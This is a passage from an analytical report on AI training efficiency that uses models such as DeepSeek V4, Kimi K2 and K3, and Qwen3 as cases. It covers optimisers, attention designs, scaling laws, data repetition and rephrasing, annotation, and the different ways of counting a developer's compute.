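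Other researchers got a similar result when they tested Muon on mixture-of-experts models with an attention design like DeepSeek's (*Muon*, 2025). Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of the FLOP AdamW needed, and with equal compute its final loss was 2–4% lower. The two figures roughly agree, since a multiplier of 2 lowered the loss by 1.8% in the worked example.

Training with fewer FLOP does not always take less time. Muon's matrix multiplications add work to every step, and how long they take depends on how the developer distributes them across its chips. *Dion* (2025) considers a training run the size of Meta's for Llama 3 405B. In theory, Muon would add 0.5% to the run's compute, but the software then available repeated the same work on many chips and would have added 24 seconds to each of about a million steps, or 278 days in total.

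Moonshot avoided most of this overhead because its circumstances happened to suit Muon, according to *Dion3* (2026). The software libraries of the time divided the optimiser's data among chips in a way that was convenient for Muon, though later versions abandoned this. Moonshot's method of splitting the model also spread Muon's work evenly, and its models consist mostly of small expert matrices, which take little compute to process. A developer training a large dense model with the same tools could have halved its FLOP and still taken longer, so the optimiser's value depends partly on the architecture.

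Muon also became unstable in larger runs. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added QK-Clip, which keeps attention scores from growing too large, and the *Kimi K2* report says that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Compute multipliers don't capture improvements like this, because researchers measure multipliers on runs that succeeded. The 6ND formula doesn't capture them either, because if a developer has to repeat a tenth of a run after a spike, the published token count normally stays the same while the chip-hours rise by a tenth.

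Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Moonshot applied Muon to each attention head separately for Kimi K3, according to its launch announcement.

### Precision, residual connections and new forms of attention

DeepSeek-V3's best-known efficiency measure is probably its 8-bit training. In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models and found that the losses differed by less than 0.25%. Training in 8-bit is faster but uses the same number of operations, so the saving appears only in chip-hours.

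The benefit of DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit arithmetic is hard to see in its training speed. Its chips averaged about the same speed as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit arithmetic may have made up for V3's slower links between chips and the traffic between its experts. If so, DeepSeek would have needed more chip-hours without it, but the published totals don't show how many more.

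DeepSeek reduced the precision of V4's expert weights to 4 bits, which for now mainly saves memory. The *DeepSeek-V4* report acknowledges that the lower precision doesn't raise peak speed on existing chips, though future chips could be a third more efficient with it.

V4 and Kimi K3 both changed the residual connections, the paths that carry information past each layer. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which all later layers read. An earlier proposal, hyper-connections, keeps several running totals and lets the model learn how to mix them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify a signal. To prevent this, it required the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so mixing can redistribute a signal but not amplify it.

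In Kimi K3, each layer can vary how much it takes from each earlier layer. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that these attention residuals lower the loss slightly but consistently, and add about 4% to the cost of training the model and 2% to the cost of running it. On the curve in the worked example, a 0.003 drop in loss would be enough to offset the added training cost.

K3 also uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in most of its layers. KDA keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. It corrects the summary as each token arrives and lets different parts fade at different rates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test by a developer other than Moonshot, on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Using KDA in place of Gated DeltaNet, a similar mechanism that Alibaba had used, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and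 raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. If these models followed the curve in the worked example, 0.02 would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.3. Because the test compares KDA with Gated DeltaNet, it doesn't show how either compares with full attention.

In the abstract of its technical report on Hugging Face, Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. The abstract doesn't define the term, and this single figure combines changes to architecture, training and data. K2 came out a year before K3, so Moonshot's yearly gain was below the threefold rate found for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, but above the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the same years. Moonshot's efficiency gap with frontier developers widened by a fifth if they improved threefold in the year between K2 and K3, and narrowed by about a sixth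 if they improved 2.1-fold.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. By the 6ND estimate, training V4 Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, against about 3.8 × 10^24 for V3.2-Exp, so the comparable efficiency multiplier for DeepSeek was at least 1.5. Here too, the training data had changed along with the architecture and the optimiser.

### Savings in training and savings in serving

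Many changes in these models were meant to make them cheaper to run. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses these results and cuts memory use to 5–13% of the usual design's, according to the introduction to Liang's interview on ChinaTalk.

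With a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations to produce each new token and 10% of its cache. The cache saving is larger against grouped-query attention, a common older design, because V3.2 was already economical. A Hugging Face article on *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4's cache at roughly 2% of that older design's, which is a saving of about a factor of 50 rather than 10.

Later releases continue in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes compressing the cache further, with lower deployment costs as a stated aim. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot switched 24 layers from attention over the whole text to DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions. Raschka regards every component change in K3 except attention residuals as an efficiency tweak.

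These savings barely affect 6ND, which ignores attention. They do reduce the actual compute needed to train on long texts and, above all, to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. For an attempt a million tokens long, V4 Pro would use about a quarter of the operations that V3.2 needed, though typical attempts are much shorter and save less. A better attention design can therefore reduce post-training compute without changing any figure that outsiders normally use.

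Developers can also accept less efficient training to reduce serving costs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, prioritized fast serving over strictly compute-optimal training when designing its 688-billion-parameter model. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3 to reduce the compute needed to process long texts. If such a choice makes training less efficient, the developer looks worse on G, the efficiency gap, even though the choice may save compute over the model's lifetime.

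### Why separate gains do not multiply

Two techniques that cut compute by factors of 2 and 3 should together cut it by a factor of 6 if their gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
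|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of marking token positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |

They then trained a "retro" Transformer without four of the changes made since 2017, and an older design, the LSTM. The next table compares the products of the separate multipliers with the measured gains. Its last row comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which reports tests of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at up to 10^19 FLOP.

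| Combination | Product of separate multipliers | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| The same changes, plus the step from LSTM to Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Model recipes (3.7) and datasets (12.0), 2019–2025 | 44 | 15 |

(The 15 compounds the podcast's joint gain of 1.57 a year over six years.)

In every row, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. One likely reason is that techniques overlap. If two prevent the same kind of instability, the second adds little. Another is that developers tune a modern model as a whole, so removing one part hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got the 1.33 from fitted curves, but when they used individual training runs they got 2.7, which is much closer to the product.

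The last row is directly relevant to Liang's estimate because it combines a gain from model recipes with a gain from data. The podcast describes the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But that analysis covers scores at one compute budget, and the combined compute multiplier is still well below the product of the separate multipliers. If Liang's two twofold gaps overlapped as much as the gains in the last two rows, measured on a logarithmic scale, the total gap would be about 2.5 to 2.7 times instead of 4. With the overlap in the first row, it would be 1.4 times.

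### Weak baselines and small scales

A multiplier also depends on how well the researchers tuned the method they compare against. An influential older study recommended dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, that difference corresponds to about a factor of 8 in compute. If they had kept dropout, the Transformer could have looked far better for reasons unrelated to its architecture.

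Developers usually spend more effort tuning their new method than the one it replaces, which biases published efficiency multipliers upwards. A fair comparison requires tuning both equally. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes for every architecture, but they still warn that better settings might exist for the architecture that performed worse.

An outdated baseline inflates the measured efficiency gain even if it is perfectly tuned. Liang said that Llama's architecture, which most Chinese developers were copying in 2024, was about two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and serving cost. A design that needs half of Llama's compute might therefore only match what frontier developers already had. The choice of baseline can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series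 of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers.

The growth in that example comes from scale. The LSTM's loss falls with an exponent of 0.067 and the Transformer's with 0.093, so the two curves move apart. For an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer's multiplier is proportional to

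C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues measured a multiplier of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, and they estimate 77 for the largest compute budgets of 2017.

Most of the smaller changes save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The retro Transformer, which leaves out the changes made since 2017, had a scaling exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two scale-dependent changes: the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

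The extrapolation is long, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain for 2023 from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had analyzed historical models and found the opposite, that changes in the exponents contributed very little. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are better evidence on this point than a fit to models that differ in many ways, but neither study covers the methods of 2025 and 2026. Ant Group's results support scale dependence for mixture-of-experts models, but Muon's saving grew only slightly with model size.

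Scale dependence disadvantages developers with little compute. Suppose two developers use the same method, whose multiplier rises by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in compute, and one has a tenth of the other's compute. The smaller developer's multiplier is about half as large, so it trails by a factor of 19 in effective compute instead of 10. Neither developer is wasting compute, and at equal capability the efficiency gap between them is 1. The smaller developer is also less likely to discover such methods, since a small experiment may show no benefit.

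### Training dynamics or data efficiency

Muon is hard to place in Liang's scheme. As an optimiser, it belongs to training dynamics, but it also improves data efficiency, because a model trained with Muon reaches the same loss on about half the tokens. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report presents Muon as a way to improve "token efficiency", because high-quality human text is running short. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) measures how many more tokens AdamW needs than Muon to reach the same loss and calls this relative data efficiency. To reach a loss of 3.2, models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW.

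In a hypothetical example, a frontier developer uses Muon to train a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A constrained developer trains a model of the same size on equally good text using AdamW, and needs 20 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss. The compute gap is a factor of 2. An analyst could attribute that factor to either training dynamics or data, but counting it under both would wrongly give a gap of 4. Liang described his data gap as needing twice the training data and computing power, so the effect of an inferior optimiser could fall under either of his factors.

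Controlled experiments suggest attributing compute savings to architecture and training dynamics when the recipe changes and the text stays the same, and to data when the text changes and the recipe stays the same. This rule puts Muon under training dynamics, but it doesn't always give a unique split. Suppose the old recipe on the old text needs 6 units of compute, changing either one alone lowers this to 3, and changing both lowers it to 2, a total reduction by a factor of 3. If the recipe changes first, it accounts for a factor of 2 and the text for a factor of 1.5. If the text changes first, the two factors are reversed.

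Outsiders can't apply this rule, because they can't rerun a developer's training. They can instead use published figures to split the gap into active parameters and tokens, the two quantities in 6ND. Kimi K2 had 14% fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and trained on 5% more tokens, even though Moonshot used the more efficient optimiser. A developer can use an efficiency gain to build a better model instead of reducing compute, so outsiders can't detect the gain from a token count alone. They can at least try to estimate the total gap, but dividing it into two factors of two is partly a convention.

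### The missing American baseline

Each multiplier in this section compares a method with an earlier or rival method whose details are public. Moonshot measured K3 against K2, and DeepSeek measured V4 against V3.2. But Moonshot's switch to Muon lowered G only if it saved more compute than American developers saved over the same period.

Some American methods are public and overlap with Chinese ones. Raschka notes that K3's experts have essentially the same design as those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers in either country can copy methods published in the other. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose the full architectures, optimisers and loss curves of their best models. A constrained developer can show that it needs 2.5 times less compute than it did a year ago, but this doesn't establish how far it is from the frontier.

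## Data efficiency

Liang's other factor of two was in data efficiency, or how much a model learns from each training token. He took it to mean that reaching the same result required twice the data and twice the compute.

Data efficiency is how much a model improves per token of training data. It differs from data quantity, the number of tokens used. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens may learn less from each than one trained on 10 trillion. Data efficiency also differs from data quality, such as how accurate and varied the text is. Better text makes training more data-efficient, but so does a better optimiser. The *Kimi K2* report therefore distinguishes token utility, the learning signal in each token, from token efficiency, the model's improvement per token.

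The value of training data can fall faster or slower than its quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, cite a classical result for yes-or-no classification, in which a dataset with a share η of wrong labels is worth only (1 − 2η)² of its size, so 15% wrong labels are enough to halve its value. In their own experiments, which added noise to translation data and web text, the effective amount of data fell more slowly than quality did.

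In reinforcement learning, a model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer attempts or tasks to learn a skill. The model generates those attempts itself, so a count of pre-training tokens doesn't include them.

### Testing the twofold claim with a scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models in 2022 to find out how loss depends on model size and data. They fitted the formula

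L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. The A term is the loss from having too small a model, and the B term is the loss from having too little data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same study.

Suppose a constrained developer's tokens are worth half as much as a frontier developer's. D of its tokens then do the work of D/2, and its loss is

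L = E + A/N^α + B/(D/2)^β

With D' = D/2, the constrained developer's compute is 6ND = 2 × 6ND'. Minimising this for a given loss is the frontier developer's problem with the compute doubled, so the best N and D' equal the frontier developer's best N and D. The constrained developer therefore trains a model of the same size on exactly twice the tokens, with twice the compute. If the frontier developer's lowest-compute run for that loss used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the constrained developer's would use 70 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens.

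This result doesn't depend on the values of A, B, α and β, which are in dispute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants don't fit data reconstructed from the original study's plots. The published β was 0.28, while refits in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) give 0.44 to 0.46. The additive form may also be wrong, because a law in *Skaling* (2026) that couples model size and data mostly predicts losses better. The doubling also holds under that law, provided that the value of a token simply multiplies the number of tokens.

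Liang's equivalence is therefore exact if both developers choose the cheapest training run, or if both train models of the same size. It fails if a developer that has trained well past the cheapest point compensates with a larger model instead of more text. At DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the loss from limited data is already small. If V3's tokens had been worth half as much, DeepSeek could have reached the same loss on the same number of tokens with a model 76% larger under the original constants, or 15% larger under the refitted ones. Training compute would have risen by the same percentage, well short of double, although the larger model would also have cost more to run. (These figures apply a law for dense models to a mixture-of-experts model, so they are rough.)

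### When unique text runs out

The doubling also assumes that the developer can find twice as much text. Otherwise it has to reuse text, and the model learns less from each pass, or epoch. A few epochs do little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

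In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how many fresh tokens a repeated one replaces, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeats fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

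In a hypothetical example, a frontier developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. A constrained developer whose tokens are half as useful needs 30 trillion to match it with a model of the same size, but has only 10 trillion unique tokens. If it trains on them five times, and each repeated token is half as useful as a fresh one, it gets the equivalent of 10 + 40/2 = 30 trillion fresh tokens. It has then processed 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 times the frontier developer's compute. With enough unique data, it would have needed twice as much.

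Eventually more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs, and any further compute within the range they tested raises the loss. If the frontier's loss is below that minimum, the constrained developer can't reach it with this method, and G has no finite value.

It is unclear how soon large models would reach that point. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of text per parameter grows, while Chai and Xiong found that they gain value. Extrapolated to V3's size and token count, Qin and colleagues' formula implies that endless repetition would add at most about 20% to the effective size of the corpus. Chai and Xiong's formula puts the half-value point at around 11 epochs for V3's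 ratio of tokens to parameters. Chai and Xiong read a token's value off measured curves, and they argue that inferring it from a fitted law, as Qin and colleagues did, magnifies small errors in the loss. That is a good reason to prefer their result at small scale, but V3 has about 100 times as many active parameters as the largest model behind their formula.

### When the architecture gets more from each token

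A better architecture can look like better data. In the Chinchilla law, doubling the value of every token has the same effect as cutting B by 18% with the original β, or by 27% with the refitted one. B and β describe a particular architecture and optimiser trained on a particular corpus, so a lower B may come from a change in the architecture, the optimiser or the corpus.

In Moonshot's small-scale tests for Kimi K2, a model that used one in 48 of its experts for each token reached a validation loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than a model that used one in eight. If two such models have the same number of active parameters, the sparser one saves compute only by training on fewer tokens. It would then look 1.69 times as data-efficient on identical text, which is the same ambiguity as with Muon.

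### What published token counts show

The table lists the pre-training token counts that developers have reported. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B are dense models, so all their parameters are active.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 390 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
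| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | about 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 720 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Llama 3.1 is the main American reference, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their leading models. It came out in July 2024, the same month as Liang's estimate.

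DeepSeek's training token count quadrupled from V2 to V4, and Alibaba's doubled from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. These increases alone don't show whether either developer's data efficiency improved or worsened, because a developer has reason to train on more text if its text is poor or if it has found a way to produce good text.

Some of the growth may be unrelated to the value of the text. Developers often train a small model for much longer than compute-optimal training would require, because a small model is cheaper to serve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. V4 Flash and V4 Pro were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but their ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of almost four because one model is smaller.

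Developers' token counts aren't in a common unit, because each developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits it differently. The developer of Motif 3, a model whose training emphasised Korean, counted 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. A developer could therefore cut its token count by a sixth by changing only its tokenizer.

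Token counts also don't separate fresh text from repeated or machine-written text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes raw tokens from effective information for this reason. Two runs with the same model size, number of unique tokens and number of epochs can end with very different losses. When Chai and Xiong trained on one block of text several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte of text higher than when they spread the repeats out. That difference is larger than the total increase in loss from repetition in most of their other runs.

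An outsider could try to correct for model size with the scaling law. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B have almost the same ECI score. Qwen3 was trained on 2.4 times as many tokens as V3, but it has only 22 billion active parameters to V3's 37 billion, and a smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, a 22-billion-parameter model would need 39 trillion tokens to match V3's loss. Alibaba used about 36 trillion, so its data efficiency would be roughly equal to DeepSeek's. With the refitted constants, a model that small couldn't match V3's loss with any number of tokens, so Alibaba's data efficiency would be far better. The result depends too much on the choice of constants for the law to resolve a factor-of-two difference. The two models also had different post-training, which affects their ECI scores but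 not the token counts.

A proper test of data efficiency would train the same architecture on the same number of tokens from two different corpora and compare the results on the same benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* compares DeepSeek's own base models, but it isn't such a test because the architecture and optimiser also changed. V4 Flash's base model scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.5 for V3.2's, but it scored 57.4 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 60.5. V4 Flash was also trained on nearly twice as many tokens as V3.2, if the compute estimate for V3.2-Exp is right.

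The experiments that Dwarkesh Podcast reported do isolate the effect of the corpus, and they showed a larger gain from better datasets than from better model recipes. Outsiders can repeat such tests on published text, such as Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, which supply about 70% of Motif 3's corpus. But Liang's claim is about the leading Chinese and American developers, and outsiders can't run the tests on their private corpora.

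### Rephrasing and other synthetic data

Moonshot has published a small experiment suited to measuring data efficiency. The company wanted Kimi K2 to learn more facts from text such as encyclopaedia articles, which a model doesn't fully learn in one pass. It had a language model rewrite each article in various styles and from various perspectives, instead of repeating the original. The model rewrote long articles in pieces, with the preceding text as context, and Moonshot then checked whether each new version matched the original in meaning.

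Moonshot tested this on an early version of K2, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over it | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Each run used the same model and source text and made ten passes in total, so the gain of 5.2 percentage points comes from the rewriting. Using a single rewritten version produced 70% of that gain. The experiment doesn't show how many tokens rewriting saves, because Moonshot didn't report how many tokens of original text would have produced 28.94%. The baseline also used the original text ten times, by which point repeated text has lost much of its value, so rewritten text could beat it and still be worth less than fresh text. Moonshot rewrote each of its large corpora at most twice and calls the use of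 synthetic data for further scaling an open research question.

Qin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which rephrased text did speed up pre-training. Maini and colleagues (2024) reported a speedup of about threefold from rephrasing web pages, and Kang and colleagues (2025) reported a five- to tenfold speedup from a mixture containing about 30% rephrased text. Either speedup would more than close a twofold gap if it carried over to frontier-scale training and frontier developers weren't already using the same method.

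Qin and colleagues' own results make the first condition doubtful. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a fixed corpus, adding either repeats or up to 16 paraphrases of each document. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. They expect from extrapolation that paraphrasing will become ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above, but Moonshot found it useful in a model with 32 billion active parameters.

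The two findings may be compatible. Qin and colleagues used a weak writer model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and measured loss on general web text. Moonshot chose text rich in facts and tested whether the model could recall facts. A model may learn more facts from paraphrases without getting much better at predicting the average web page. Moonshot's result is better evidence about large models because it needs no extrapolation, but it covers only one skill.

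The compute used to write the new text should be subtracted from each of these savings. Generating a token takes a third as many operations per active parameter as training on one, so if the model writing the text is as large as the one being trained, each rewritten token takes a third more compute than an ordinary one. If 30% of the text is rewritten, this adds about 10% to the training compute, which is small beside a threefold saving. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, however, the writing model was nearly three times the size of the largest model they trained, so including its compute would have nearly doubled the total per paraphrased token for that model and raised it far more for the smaller ones. They excluded this compute on the grounds that paraphrasing happens outside the training loop.

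Token counts don't show help from stronger models either. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom used stronger open models to generate some of the 8.2 trillion tokens in A.X K2's corpus.

### Tasks, graders and expert annotation

Post-training needs different data, especially tasks and graders, which score the model's attempts. For mathematics and much programming, a grader can be a program. For work such as writing a report, people have traditionally compared or scored answers, and developers have trained a separate model to predict their judgments. People also write example solutions and rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. Developers call all this human work annotation or labelling.

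For V4, DeepSeek dropped the separate scoring model. The model grades its own attempts against rubrics during training, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of varied human annotations. Moonshot similarly had K2 judge its own outputs on tasks without a checkable answer. Both methods replace some human work with compute.

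Liang nevertheless says that the gap with American developers lies mainly in high-quality annotation and in AI research, according to an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, published in translation by The Lowdown, a Momentum Works newsletter. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, while Chinese developers had been working seriously on annotation for only half a year. He adds that the speed of expansion has a limit "that isn't set by money or cards" (AI chips), and expects Chinese developers to largely solve the problem within a year.

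Liang seems to contradict this elsewhere in the same transcript. He says that DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality annotation as American developers, because expert work costs as much in China as in the US. DeepSeek therefore labels the cheaper data first, and half of its core researchers work on labelling. Both answers could be true if money limits how much annotation DeepSeek can buy and time limits how quickly it can expand the work. But Liang was speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to describe a weakness as temporary.

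If the main gap between developers is in annotation, a count of training compute will barely reflect it. Suppose a developer buys a million expert-written solutions of 5,000 tokens each. Training V4 Pro once on all 5 billion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.015% of its pre-training compute. The experts' own work adds no FLOP, so two developers could report the same training compute even if only one had these solutions.

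The gap does affect G, because G also depends on capability. The two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B that Alibaba released in April and July 2025 have the same listed compute but differ by almost six ECI points. At the conversion rate derived from Ho and colleagues' fit, that equals more than a fourfold difference in compute, as large as the gap Liang described in 2024. Some of the improvement probably came from additional reinforcement learning, which the compute estimate leaves out. Outsiders can't tell how much came from better tasks, graders or annotation.

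That conversion is only notional if a model can't learn from extra pre-training what it would have learned from the missing annotation. A developer might have a G of 4 but gain little from four times as many chips and a lot from another year of expert work. Measuring the gap directly would require knowing the number of tasks and the hours of expert work behind each model, and developers seldom publish either.

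## Compute shared inside one developer

Expert annotation hardly shows up in a count of training compute, and neither does most of the work that a developer's chips do. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek had matched leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, according to leaked minutes described in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He could have meant any of three quantities:

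- The compute of the final training run is the number of operations that produced the released model. Outsiders usually estimate it with 6ND.
- R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs, data generation and models that the developer never releases.
- The installed stock is all the AI chips a developer can use on a given date, including those that serve customers. It is a capacity, in FLOP per second, while the other two are totals, in FLOP.

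Each quantity gives a different r, the constrained developer's compute as a share of the frontier developer's. The efficiency gap G is proportional to r, so it changes by the same factor. An analyst who knows only the stocks can convert them:

r for final runs = r for stocks × (constrained developer's share of chip time in final runs / frontier developer's share)

Suppose a constrained developer has a twentieth of a frontier developer's chips but puts 30% of its chip time into final runs, while the frontier developer puts in 10% (invented shares). The ratio of their final-run compute is then 3/20, and the estimate of G triples. With a lag of eight months and frontier progress worth a factor of 26 in compute each year, the rate derived from Ho and colleagues' fit, G rises from 0.44 to 1.3. The constrained developer needs less than half as much compute as its rival for the same result if judged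 by its chip stock, but a third more if judged by its final runs. If it put only 5% of its chip time into final runs, perhaps because it was serving a popular free chatbot, G would be 0.22.

The growth rate g in the lag formula must measure the same quantity as r. OpenAI's installed compute quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Yearly growth was therefore by a factor of about 4 for installed compute, less than 2 for R&D compute spending and less than 1 for the final training run.

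Liang's fourfold claim of 2024 was about the compute needed to reach a given result, so the compute used in the final run is the closest match. The other two quantities matter because outsiders often have only those.

### One cluster, several uses

In ChinaTalk's translation of his 2024 interview, Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster's chips at any time without approval. Experiments and final runs therefore compete for the same machines, and the cluster's size doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

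DeepSeek also shares chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes a common pool that the two companies use for trading, research, and training and serving models. Attributing the whole pool to DeepSeek overstates its compute, but counting only the chips DeepSeek bought itself could leave out most of those used for its early models.

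Cloud groups raise the same problem on a larger scale. Alibaba uses its chips to run its shops and its cloud customers' programs as well as to train Qwen, and it doesn't appear to have published the split. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, so counting all of that compute as DeepMind's would more than double DeepMind's total. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, in large part because DeepMind's share is uncertain.

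Some chips are of little use for training large models. Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips in a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The companies use these chips for simpler work such as prefilling, in which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer. A count of all AI chips includes them, although they may contribute nothing to a final training run.

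### Rented chips and chips abroad

Counting the chips a developer owns would be even worse, because OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax would appear to have almost no compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

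A count of chips in use is better, but rented capacity can change within weeks. A developer that rents 20,000 chips for three months uses 5,000 chip-years. A count on 31 December would show either 20,000 chips or none, depending on whether the lease included that date.

Many of the chips that Chinese developers rent are in other countries, so a count of China's stock misses them. The models contain some evidence of which chips were used. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. A few of these values survive training unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that the researcher Will DePue ran the same software on a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and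 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of values he had selected in DeepSeek V4 Flash. A rented GB200, another Blackwell chip, reproduced all 13 rows he tested in Kimi K3.

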